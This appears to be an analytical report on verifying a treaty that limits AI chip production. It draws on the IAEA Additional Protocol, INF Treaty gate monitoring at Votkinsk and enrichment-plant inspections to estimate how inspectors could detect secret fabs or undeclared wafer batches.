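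A plant of this size would need very few lithography machines. If each wafer went through lithography 80 times, a machine that exposed 200 wafers an hour could do a month's lithography in about four days. The plant would also need dozens of other types of machine, plus spares, but not many of each. Chips made this way would be very expensive, but that might not matter to a government that couldn't get them any other way.

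The example uses the top of Baker's range, but an Ascend 950 has about half the computing performance of an H100. Matching 100,000 H100s would therefore take about twice as many wafers, and a yield of 10% instead of 50% would multiply that number by five. With both changes, the plant would process 2,300 wafers a month, still less than a twentieth of a large fab's output.

### The signs of a fab

A full-size fab is hard to hide during construction. It needs cleanrooms, foundations that resist vibration, and buildings for air handling and chemicals. The Guanlan plants share a distinctive style, which helped the Financial Times connect them. But a production line making a few hundred wafers a month would fit inside an ordinary-looking factory or a spare hall at an existing fab. The EUV prototype took up most of a factory floor, and it seems to have been discovered through people rather than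 satellite images.

**Power use** could similarly reveal a large fab, which can draw 100 megawatts or more around the clock and must release the resulting heat. Wasil and colleagues list thermal images among the ways to detect unauthorised chip plants. They also point out that the owner of a secret data centre could build underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, and a fab could do the same. The small plant in the example might need only a few megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial city.

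Fabs also use a lot of ultrapure water and gases. They usually purify ordinary water on site, so an outsider would look for a treatment plant, an unusually large water supply or fluoride in the wastewater. Large fabs often have a nitrogen plant next door, with tall columns that show up in satellite images. These are good signs of chipmaking or a similar industry, such as solar-cell or display manufacturing, which uses many of the same supplies. Deliveries of light-sensitive chemicals for advanced lithography would be a more specific sign, as long as the suppliers kept honest records.

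**Purchases of machines** have provided some of the best evidence about China. Customs records and suppliers' accounts show large movements of money and equipment that are hard to explain away, such as Huawei's $7.3 billion. These records are less useful for tracing where a machine ends up. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala describe companies that have machines delivered to a warehouse and later move them to any fab they like. Wasil and colleagues write that buyers can also hide behind shell companies.

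A machine's type doesn't show which chips it will make, either. CSIS's industry sources said that fabs can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment when they switch between 14-nanometre chips and chips at 10 nanometres or better. American rules once restricted only items "uniquely required" for the more advanced chips. Suppliers could truthfully say that very little equipment met that description, and officials often approved the sales.

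**Spare parts and service records** may reveal more than the original sale. Chipmaking machines break down, wear out parts and need regular visits from specialists, so their makers often know where a machine is, how heavily it is used and when it last ran. If a phone-chip fab stopped ordering parts for a machine, inspectors could ask to see it. They could also ask why a fab was buying parts for 12 machines when it had declared ten.

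Existing export controls have probably made suppliers' service records less useful as evidence. In October 2022 the United States restricted parts, updates and maintenance for advanced Chinese fabs, so American suppliers now have fewer reasons to visit them. A treaty that relied on service records would need to let the servicing continue. Owners can also get parts from other sources. Jacobs reports that engineers took components for the EUV prototype from older ASML, Nikon and Canon machines and bought others at auction.

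Staff movements can reveal a project before it has a product. The EUV team included former ASML engineers, and a sudden run of departures from a specialised company is a useful warning. The project's managers clearly knew this. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* reports that some recruits received identity cards under false names and had to use aliases inside the compound. The wider effort involved thousands of engineers, and people familiar with it still talked to Reuters. That is encouraging for anyone who relies on whistleblowers, although the disclosure took most of a year.

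Teardowns of finished chips give the clearest evidence of what a fab can make. They showed how advanced SMIC's process was, and that Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained TSMC dies and Korean HBM. But they don't help with chips that a government keeps for itself, and they can identify the company that made a die but not the building where it was made.

### Finding a building without learning what it makes

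Of the methods on this list, only teardowns reliably show what a fab produces. Most of the others can show that a building is probably a chip plant, but an outsider would still largely be guessing about what it makes.

Photographs can settle little about how a fab is used, as two of SMIC's fabs show. They are connected by an enclosed bridge with an automated track that can carry wafers between them. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala explain that the two can work as a single fab in practice, but American rules treated them as separate. One was on the Entity List because it made advanced chips, while the other could import equipment for making older ones. In Shenzhen, a start-up called Pengjin was building a clean room across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker on the Entity List. Pengjin was not on the list and could buy almost any Western machine.

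Satellite images show the bridge and the street, but not what crosses them. The three analysts conclude that regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that they can't control how a machine is used after it enters the country. That approach makes sense for export controls, because a government can respond by refusing to sell the machines. Under a treaty that allows some production, inspectors would have to enter the fabs. They would also need access to the neighbouring buildings, because otherwise the owner could declare only half of a fab.

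### If China made all its own machines

Purchase tracking works today because Chinese fabs still depend on foreign equipment and services. In 2023, industry experts told CSIS that China's equipment companies together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced machine that a 7-nanometre fab needs. No 7-nanometre fab ran without American technology. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala thought that if the United States cut off every machine and service with American content, China's existing fabs would be badly handicapped within six months and might stop working.

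That dependence is shrinking. Kwang and Lee write in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that China has reportedly begun mass production of immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer. By the earlier calculation, diverting one or two of the roughly 20 machines expected in 2027 might be enough for a small secret line.

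Chinese fabs are helping local equipment suppliers catch up. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala report that the fabs often install a local machine next to a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, so that the local company can learn from the foreign machine's readings. Huawei has backed its own equipment maker, SiCarrier.

Chinese EUV machines are further off. In October 2026 a Chinese company called Landau Flint showed a prototype EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). Its staff expected series production to take another three to five years. One of its systems produces a little over 15 watts of EUV light, while commercial machines need hundreds of watts. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to succeed in producing advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

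Purchase tracking would weaken gradually as China learned to make more of what its fabs need. Inspectors could still detect a secret fab from foreign sales records as long as it regularly imported even one essential machine, part or chemical. The last items that China learns to make will therefore matter most to inspectors, and these may be obscure parts or chemicals rather than lithography machines. Stockpiles would weaken the method sooner, because a fab with five years of spare parts would not need to order more during that time.

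After that, inspectors would have to monitor Chinese equipment makers the same way as foreign ones. They would count lithography machines as they left the factory and follow each one to a declared fab. This should be manageable while the numbers are small. But it would depend on China's cooperation, whereas ASML's sales records are in the Netherlands, where Beijing can't alter them.

### What happened when nuclear inspectors stayed at declared sites

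For two decades, the IAEA relied on a system that could miss undeclared facilities. From the early 1970s, it signed Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements with members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which cover the nuclear material that a state declares. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under these agreements, and Baker finds that the safeguards did not alert the agency to any of them.

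Iraq was the most serious case. It ran its secret weapons programme in buildings next to those inspectors were visiting, and came close to making a bomb. Other countries learned this only after defeating Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. SMIC's two connected fabs are worryingly similar, because in both cases the building next door was the obvious place to look and the rules didn't cover it.

Baker collects four explanations that experts have given for the gap, usually without much evidence. Negotiators believed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that most states could not master the whole process of making nuclear fuel. They also expected states to reject wider access, and had no good methods for finding secret plants anyway.

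People now make similar arguments about chips, and the first two deserve particular suspicion. Intelligence agencies did not reliably find and report Iraq's nuclear programme. The belief that most states lacked the technical ability was reasonable at first but became outdated, and by then the safeguards agreements were hard to change. A chip treaty written around China's present dependence on foreign chipmaking machines could become outdated in the same way.

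### What the Additional Protocol changed

After 1991 the IAEA began to use powers that it already had but had neglected, such as taking environmental samples and asking for plant designs earlier. It also drew up the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that joins must declare much more:

- other buildings on the same site as a nuclear plant
- uranium mines and mills
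- closed nuclear facilities
- nuclear research that uses no nuclear material
- factories that make relevant equipment, such as centrifuges

Inspectors can generally visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country, and to look around the site if the results don't resolve their question. If the state says it can't provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, for example at a neighbouring location.

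A chip agreement could copy most of this list. It would cover the buildings around each fab, closed production lines, equipment makers and lithography laboratories. Under such an agreement, China would have had to declare both Pengjin's clean room and the EUV laboratory in Shenzhen. If it had left out the laboratory, evidence that the laboratory existed would have been enough to show a violation, without proof of what the machine was for.

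Inspectors took environmental samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Chip inspectors would have no such traces. They could see that a secret fab was a chip plant, but once its operator had removed the wafers and masks, they might not be able to tell which chips it had made. The simplest remedy is to make any undeclared advanced fab a violation, whatever it produces.

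The protocol also made intelligence more useful, because it lets the IAEA visit a suspected site and report what it finds. Under the older agreements, the agency could do little with a tip, and an accusation based only on one government's secret information would not have been credible. Chip inspectors could use the same power, since Beijing and Washington would each dismiss an unsupported accusation from the other. But someone would still have to supply the tip, as intelligence agencies did in Syria, North Korea and Iran.

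No state is known to have built a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while under the protocol, but Baker calls the protocol nearly untested. It may have deterred states, or few may have wanted to try. Even honest states can wait a long time for a clear result. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

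Many states have never joined the protocol, because it is optional and each government has to ratify it. Baker concludes that an agreement should include flexible powers from the start. The United States and China might accept wider access more easily before either has a particular building to protect.

### Could anyone build the whole supply chain in secret?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips partly because the chip supply chain is so narrow. Huawei, for example, had government backing and billions of dollars but still relied on TSMC for many of its best logic dies and on South Korea for HBM. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* notes that ASML took nearly two decades to perfect EUV machines for commercial use, and that each weighs about 180 tons. A government would find it extremely hard to develop this whole supply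 chain from nothing in secret.

China's surprise advances in chipmaking don't refute that view, because they came from known companies in known cities that did better than expected with equipment they largely already had. None of them involved a complete secret supply chain. This is weak reassurance, though, because outsiders can only count the secrets that came out. Much of what they know about China's chips also comes from companies that wanted attention, which a company breaking a treaty would avoid. Huawei, for example, launched its phone while the US commerce secretary was visiting China, and it publishes its plans for future AI chips.

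A cheater could avoid building everything from scratch by setting aside machines, parts and memory before the treaty took effect. China's chip companies have shown how quickly they can stockpile. The United States announced restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. Treaty negotiations would probably last years, giving a cheater much more time to stockpile.

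A secret EUV fab therefore looks very unlikely this decade. A small 7-nanometre-class line is much more plausible, especially in or beside a declared fab, where deliveries, power use and engineers would attract little attention. Its chips would be well behind Nvidia's, but 100,000 of them could still matter if everyone else had stopped making AI chips.

The best defence against undeclared fabs would be to start counting advanced lithography machines before the treaty takes effect. ASML, Nikon and Canon could list every one they have sold, and Chinese companies could do the same for theirs. Inspectors would then ask to see each machine or proof that it was destroyed. The first count would be laborious, and some machines would be missing because their owners had honestly lost track of them or broken them up for parts. Without this count, inspectors could watch every new sale and still miss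 a fab that uses machines bought years earlier.

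## Gate monitoring at missile factories under the INF Treaty

Inspectors at a fab's gate would learn far fewer of its secrets than inspectors on its production lines. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, kept inspectors at the gates of each other's missile factories for 13 years under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

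The Soviet factory, the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, posed much the same problem as a fab that makes both phone chips and AI chips. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was going to keep making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The main difference was inside the canister, where the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in the SS-25.

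The negotiators made inspection easier by restricting the design of permitted missiles. Article VI of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (State Department, 1987) let a permitted missile have one stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile, but not two. A chip agreement could similarly set a maximum die size for everything a phone-chip fab makes. Designers of large laptop processors would have to use other fabs, but inspectors would have fewer borderline cases to argue about.

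### What the resident inspectors could do

From July 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union could each keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Americans monitored a plant at Votkinsk, and the Soviets monitored Hercules Plant Number 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The inspectors could patrol the fence and check what came out, but they could not enter the plant.

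The treaty's inspection protocol required every vehicle that could hold a banned missile to leave through a single gate. The plant could have at most two other exits, with sensors on them. The host had to declare each large, heavy shipment before it reached the gate, and the inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle coming out. What they could do next depended on its size and on the host's declaration:

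- If the vehicle was too small or too light to hold a banned missile, they had to let it go.
- If it was big enough but the host said it held no missile, they could look inside. The host then had to prove that any large container was harmless.
- If the host said it held a permitted missile, they could measure the canister and scan it with an imaging machine. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and measure the stages inside.

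The size limit kept the work manageable. Between 400 and 500 vehicles a week went in and out of the Magna plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet inspectors could ignore the cargo of any vehicle below the size limit, and they measured the rest with simple tools, including a striped pole. The Americans at Votkinsk had an infrared scanner and 28 television cameras, while Magna had four cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

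The United States agreed not to inspect any shipment smaller than an SS-20 canister, which left a gap because the missile without its front section was smaller than that. In return, the Soviet Union promised that nothing between those two sizes would leave the plant. A fab could similarly promise to ship wafers only in standard sealed carriers. Inspectors who found a loose wafer in a van would then have proof of a violation without needing to know what was on the wafer.

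Opening eight canisters a year was a fairly weak check by itself. Suppose that 80 missiles a year left Votkinsk (an invented figure) and that ten of them were SS-20s in SS-25 canisters. Eight random openings would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one SS-20. If only one of the 80 were an SS-20, the chance would be 10%. The United States therefore wanted to scan every missile.

### The dispute over CargoScan

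The American scanner, CargoScan, was a large X-ray machine that could show the length and diameter of a missile's stages through the canister. The treaty allowed "non-damaging" imaging equipment but did not specify the machine or how to use it. The two governments signed a memorandum on these details in December 1989, more than 18 months after the treaty took effect.

The United States declared CargoScan ready in February 1990, but Soviet officials disagreed. They objected to how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, to the joint operating procedures and to the X-ray safety rules, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They also said the machine did not quite match the memorandum. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that the Soviets mainly wanted to stop CargoScan from photographing more of the missile than it needed to measure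 its dimensions.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The American commander asked for a scan, and the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments talked. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the factory faced fines for late delivery. The Soviets said the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay.

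On 9 March the Soviets announced that they would move the railcar without a scan. The American commander instead used one of the eight openings allowed each year, and the inspectors saw three stages, as expected for an SS-25. Two more missiles then left with only manual checks. The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days they agreed on technical changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept the scanner effective. It was scanning missiles by the end of March. According to Lifflander, the United States called the incident an "ambiguity", not a violation.

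The Americans at Votkinsk worked for almost 21 months without their most important instrument. Later negotiators seem to have learned from this. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*, part of the treaty on long-range missiles, lists the equipment for gate monitoring and how to use it. A chip agreement would need at least as much detail on any scanner or camera, including its resolution, who keeps the images and who decides whether it is working properly. Chipmakers would probably object, as the Soviets did, that the equipment could reveal more than inspectors needed to know.

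But negotiators can't foresee everything, so a standing committee that can change technical rules is also useful. The two sides amended the INF memorandum 16 times, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). It also helps to have a fallback when an inspection method is in dispute. INF inspectors could open a canister, so they could settle what was in the first railcar while the diplomats argued about the X-rays. Under MIRI's draft, a similar dispute over a camera could keep a fab's AI lines shut.

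### What the monitoring found and cost

There is no public record of inspectors finding a banned missile at either gate. This is consistent with both countries obeying the rules at those plants. The monitoring may have helped deter cheating, though nobody can say how much. Ford (2020) writes in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a State Department review, that the two governments eventually resolved all the treaty's early problems.

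The serious problems arose elsewhere. In March 1990 it emerged that East Germany had 24 SS-23s, a banned missile type that Votkinsk had assembled. The Soviet government said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect. Either way, inspectors who arrived in July 1988 could not have seen missiles that had already left. Inspectors at a fab's gate would likewise miss any AI chips shipped before the agreement began.

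The treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001, before Russia's best-known violation. By Ford's account, Russia was secretly developing a banned cruise missile by the mid-2000s and began flight tests in 2008, and the United States formally found a violation in 2014. Inspectors at Votkinsk would probably not have caught it, because their rules covered ballistic missiles. Even so, a chip agreement should let inspectors stay for as long as the limits on production last.

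The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated what the two gates cost the United States. The last column extends those estimates over the full 13 years.

| Gate | Setting up | Each year | Over 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votkinsk, as inspector | $45–50 million | $10–20 million | $175–310 million |
| Magna, as host | $105–110 million | $20–30 million | $365–500 million |

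*All figures are in 1990 dollars.*

Hosting inspectors cost about twice as much as sending them. The main reason was reportedly $100 million of work to protect communications near Magna from Soviet eavesdropping. Governments that let foreign inspectors live beside a leading fab would also worry about eavesdropping.

CargoScan cost about $40 million, including its development. Together with the set-up costs at Votkinsk, that would be over $200 million at today's prices, about as much as one EUV lithography machine. Monitoring a single fab gate therefore looks affordable. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC have fewer than 80 modern plants between them, by the count that Baker used, so monitoring them all with teams of 30 would take up to 2,400 inspectors. If each plant cost as much per year as Votkinsk, the total would be at most $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, or roughly $2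 billion to $4 billion now, excluding the hosts' costs.

GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), an American audit of the treaty, also recommends that governments find and hire inspectors and linguists four to six months before a treaty takes effect, and that they let private companies respond to proposals that affect their property. Both points apply to fabs, most of which belong to companies.

### What a gate could do at a fab

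Baker would also put portal monitoring at fabs, but the INF method depended on the banned item being large. Baker's lower threshold for a serious violation is 10,000 H100-sized dies. Making that many takes about 227 wafers, which would fit in ten ordinary carriers in a small van. The loose dies would weigh about 15 kilograms, so one employee could carry them out in a rucksack.

Fabs normally ship whole wafers and leave packaging plants to cut them into chips. If a treaty banned cutting wafers at the fab, the smallest item inspectors had to look for would be a disc 30 centimetres across. They would have to check suitcases and parcels but not pockets. They would also need some way to confirm that nobody had hidden a wafer saw in the fab.

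A gate would work well for counting sealed carriers. The illustrative fab ships 50,000 wafers a month, or about 460 25-wafer carriers a week, which is close to the number of vehicles that used the Magna plant. Inspectors could also weigh each carrier to detect an extra wafer, since a wafer weighs about 130 grams and would show up on a good scale.

Inspectors could also compare the number of wafers going out with the number of blank ones coming in. The comparison would be rough, because wafers spend months in production. If a fab has 100,000 wafers inside at any time, a 1% counting error is 1,000 wafers, enough for about 44,000 good dies. Fabs also use up many wafers on tests, which would give a cheater an excuse for some of the missing ones. The gate count would be much more useful alongside Baker's sensors on the machines.

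Inspectors could then **match each shipment to a record**. As at Votkinsk, the operator would declare each shipment before it reached the gate, stating the product, the number of wafers and the destination. Inspectors would seal the carriers, and others at the packaging plant would check that the same seals arrived unbroken, so a driver could not drop off a few carriers along the way without being detected. The same checks would also help with the half-finished wafers that TSMC sends between fabs.

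The INF method best suits chipmaking machines, because they are large and few. Even in pieces, an EUV machine fills many big crates. INF inspectors checked only what left the plant, but inspectors at a fab would also have to check what enters, since a new machine coming in is as important as an old one going out. Photomasks would be much harder to control, because each is a plate about 15 centimetres square and a few employees could carry in a full set over a week.

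The fence would also have to enclose the right buildings. INF inspectors could rely on a single main gate because the treaty limited the exits. Two SMIC fabs in China are connected by an enclosed bridge that carries wafers, so they would need one fence around both or an inspection post on the bridge.

### Why inspectors would also have to identify the chips

A sealed carrier of AI wafers looks and weighs almost the same as one of phone wafers, so even a perfect count would not reveal that an operator had mislabeled them. This doesn't matter if the state has promised to close the fab, because any wafer at the gate would then be a violation. If the fab still makes phone chips, inspectors need a way to check the wafers themselves, equivalent to opening a missile canister under the INF Treaty.

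Inspectors would have to open carriers far more often than eight times a year. Suppose that 1% of the carriers hold banned wafers. Opening eight at random would give inspectors only about an 8% chance of finding one, while opening 230 a year, or fewer than five a week, would give them about a 90% chance. They could check the size of the dies and the other signs described earlier for telling AI chips from phone chips, though designs split into small dies would pose the same difficulty.

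The gate is a good place for this check because every carrier has to pass the inspectors, so the operator can't leave one off the list. The inspectors can also choose a carrier after it arrives. They would need a small clean room there to open carriers without ruining the wafers. A scanner that could read the pattern of dies through a closed carrier would be faster, but engineers would first have to show that it works on stacked wafers and doesn't damage the chips.

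Even with these checks, inspectors at the gate would miss chips that never leave. A missile is of little use inside the factory that built it, but AI chips can work anywhere with power, cooling and a data cable. A state could add a secret packaging line and a data centre inside the fence, and bring in the memory as ordinary supplies. By the earlier figures, 10,000 H100s would need about 12 megawatts, which might not stand out at a fab that already uses 100 megawatts. Inspectors would have to go inside the site to rule this out.

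## Unannounced inspections at uranium enrichment plants

IAEA inspectors go inside uranium enrichment plants, whereas American inspectors at Votkinsk never got past the gate. In both enrichment plants and fabs, much the same machines can make a permitted product or a banned one, and the owners try to keep secret how those machines work.

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel with up to 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is around 90%. A gas centrifuge separates the isotopes by spinning a uranium gas at high speed. Each machine raises the concentration only slightly, so operators pipe many together into cascades. To make weapons-grade uranium, an operator can connect the cascades so that the product of one feeds the next. Boyer (2014) calculates in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that a plant making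 3.5% reactor fuel has done 63% of the work needed to reach 90%.

### The Hexapartite compromise

Operators at first kept inspectors out of the halls that hold the cascades. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a transcript from PNNL, an American government laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that the operator of the Dutch plant at Almelo refused inspectors' request to enter. Inspectors could work outside the halls, but from there they couldn't rule out that the plant was enriching uranium too far. According to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017), disputes like this held up a model agreement for over a decade.

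In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) began talks with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Progress was slow. Walker found that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Netherlands, their partner in a joint enrichment project, would settle terms for the Almelo plant without them. West Germany and Japan also disagreed with the United States about whether safeguards should cover undeclared activities. The group still agreed on practical measures in March 1983, and the United States and Britain, which had nuclear weapons, promised to accept them at their own plants. The United States and China might similarly agree on who may enter a fab while still disagreeing about the purpose of the agreement.

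The negotiators had looked for ways to keep inspectors out. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) narrowed 290 combinations of instruments, locations and rules down to ten for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. In one option, inspectors would wait outside while plant staff carried a sealed radiation detector through the hall. Inspectors would have needed proof of where the detector was and whether the staff were using it correctly, which the researchers doubted was practicable. Detectors also couldn't confirm that the pipes matched the declared design, so someone had to look at them.

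The agreed solution was "limited-frequency unannounced access", which Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, summarises from the project's own text. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, give the numbers for plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, enough to fuel seven or eight large reactors:

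| | Outside the cascade halls | Inside the cascade halls |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Check that no declared uranium is missing | Check that the plant makes no highly enriched uranium |
| Visits a year | 12 to 15 | 4 to 12 |
| Notice | Scheduled | Entry within two hours of asking |
| Typical work | Weigh and sample cylinders, audit records | Look at pipes, measure radiation, take samples |

Inspectors could ask to enter the halls during a scheduled visit or turn up unannounced. The operators made a big concession in agreeing to two hours, since standard safeguards agreements provide for between 24 hours' and a week's notice of routine inspections, according to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025).

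The unannounced visits also required little inspector time. A sample plan that the IAEA published in 1985 allots 116 inspector-days a year to one plant: 50 for the annual inventory, 54 for ten interim visits, and 12 for twelve unannounced visits, each by one inspector for one day.

### What inspectors may do and see in the halls

Inside the halls, inspectors compare the cascades and the pipes that pass through the walls with drawings or photographs. They may also measure radiation, sample the gas at certain points and put seals on valves and flanges, the joints where someone could attach a new pipe. The project recommended a "go/no-go" instrument for these visits, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*. It shows whether the gas is below 20% uranium-235, the threshold for highly enriched uranium. Inspectors don't need the exact figure. Inspectors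 at a fab could similarly use an instrument that reports only whether a wafer's dies exceed a size limit, which would reveal much less than a photograph.

The IAEA bases the number of visits on how long an operator would need to rearrange the cascades and then make enough highly enriched uranium for roughly one bomb. This is a sensible rule for fabs too, with the number of visits based on how long a banned batch spends on the line.

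Plants protect their secrets mainly by choosing the route inspectors take. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) suggests fixed inspection routes and visual barriers that hide the centrifuge technology but leave the important pipes in view. Operators may use curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors out of an area isn't enough. Sensitive drawings can stay at the plant, in a store that both the state and the IAEA have sealed.

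A fixed inspection route works at an enrichment plant because the pipes don't move. Wafers move around a fab all day, so an operator could keep banned ones off the route. Fab inspectors would need a fixed route for inspecting machines, plus the right to have any wafer carrier brought to them.

### What the visits missed at first

Inspectors under the 1983 arrangement could miss an operator who brought in undeclared uranium, enriched it to an ordinary reactor grade and took it to a secret plant for further enrichment. The declared accounts would balance, and inspectors in the halls would see a plant working normally. Boyer and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the IAEA had no means of detecting this, even though it was visiting some plants up to 21 times a year.

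One proposal was a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer in which the operator records every day which cylinders it has connected and where. Inspectors arrive at a random time and compare the plant with that day's record. The operator therefore has to commit to its record before it knows whether inspectors are coming. The IAEA later included mailboxes and random visits in its model safeguards approach.

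An unreported batch of AI wafers under a counting agreement poses much the same problem. Every day, a fab could send inspectors a locked list of each wafer carrier, its contents and its position. The operator could then no longer relabel a carrier when inspectors arrived. It could still lie in the list, but it would have to do so every day for three months, and any visit might expose it.

Environmental sampling, which the IAEA added in the 1990s, improved detection more than any change to the inspection timetable. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks it for particles of highly enriched uranium. Before this, inspectors had to arrive while the plant was making weapons-grade uranium or before it had restored the original piping. With sampling, they could find evidence of production that had already ended. They have to avoid contaminating the samples, and they need to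 know the site's history, because old particles can look like a new violation. Sampling is also little help in detecting undeclared feed, since extra reactor-grade uranium leaves the same traces as the declared product.

Since chips leave no such traces and the operator keeps the machine logs, fab inspectors have to arrive while the batch is still there.

### How often a random visit would catch a batch

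Large enrichment plants can make enough uranium for a bomb too quickly for occasional visits alone to catch it in time. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) modelled a plant with eight units. If the operator rearranged one unit to enrich the output of the other seven, the plant could make enough weapons-grade uranium in a month for about 17 bombs. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) concluded that unannounced visits are effective against such misuse only if making enough uranium for one bomb takes about 20 to 30 days, which is likely only at small plants.

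A fab is much slower, commonly taking a day or slightly more for each patterned layer. An advanced chip can have around 80 layers, so 90 days is a fair estimate of a wafer's time on the line.

Suppose inspectors arrive at random times, at an average rate of *r* visits a year, and each visit has a probability *d* of detecting a banned batch that is on the line. The average number of visits during the batch's 90 days is r × 90/365, and the average number of successful ones is r × d × 90/365. If the visits are independent of each other, the chance that none succeeds is exp(−r × d × 90/365), so:

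**chance of detection = 1 − exp(−r × d × 90/365)**

The table also shows the results if the fab finishes the batch in 60 days, as it might for a priority order, or in 180 days.

| Days on the line | 6 visits, d = 1 | 6 visits, d = 0.5 | 12 visits, d = 1 | 12 visits, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 63% | 39% | 86% | 63% |
| 90 | 77% | 52% | 95% | 77% |
| 180 | 95% | 77% | 99.7% | 95% |

The IAEA aims for a 50% chance of detecting, within a year, the diversion of enough low-enriched uranium for about one bomb. Six visits a year with d at 0.5 would just meet that standard for a 90-day batch.

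Doubling *d* helps exactly as much as doubling the number of visits, but a high *d* is hard to achieve. If a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month and each spends three months on the line, about 150,000 wafers are on the line at any time. If 500 of them are banned, the sampling formula given earlier implies that inspectors would have to examine about 210 random wafers to have an even chance of finding at least one banned wafer. That is a lot for one visit, unless a machine can read the wafers quickly.

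The lack of traces also makes a banned batch harder to detect. If the batch left evidence that lasted for a year after it had gone, as uranium particles can, six visits with d at 0.5 would have a 98% chance of detecting it instead of 52%.

The formula treats the number of visits as an average, so some years would have more than six and some fewer. Boyer and colleagues use a different formula for a fixed number of random visits, 1 − (1 − T/T₀)^r, where r is the number of visits, T is the number of days on which the violation is visible and T₀ is the number of days on which inspectors might come. With perfect detection, the chance of catching a 90-day batch is 82% for six visits and 97% for twelve, slightly higher than when six and twelve are averages. But if the number is fixed and inspectors have used all six visits by the end of September, the operator can start a batch on 1 October and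 finish before the new year, knowing that nobody will come. A fab agreement should therefore set an average over several years, or let inspectors keep the number of visits they have left secret.

### Why known dates are weaker

If inspectors visited every 60 days, a batch that takes 90 days would be on the line for at least one visit, and half of such batches would be there for two. This schedule would be better than random timing if the operator did nothing to prepare. With d at 0.5, inspectors would have about a 63% chance of detection, compared with 52% for six random visits.

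But the operator would prepare for a scheduled visit. The day before, it could send 20 carriers to another building, or leave them in place and change their labels in the tracking software. This would delay a batch that takes three months by perhaps a day or two. If these precautions cut *d* from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance of detection would fall to about 15%. Scheduled visits become worse than random ones once the warning lowers *d* below about 0.4, which wouldn't be difficult for the operator to achieve.

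A compromise is to inspect on one random day in every 60-day period. With perfect detection, this would catch about 98% of batches that started at random times, because it avoids the long gaps that fully random visits sometimes leave. But an operator could wait for a visit early in a period and start a batch as soon as the inspectors left. If the visit fell on the first day, there would be no other for the next 59 days, and the chance of detection would fall to about 50%. Fully random visits don't have this weakness, because inspectors could return the next morning.

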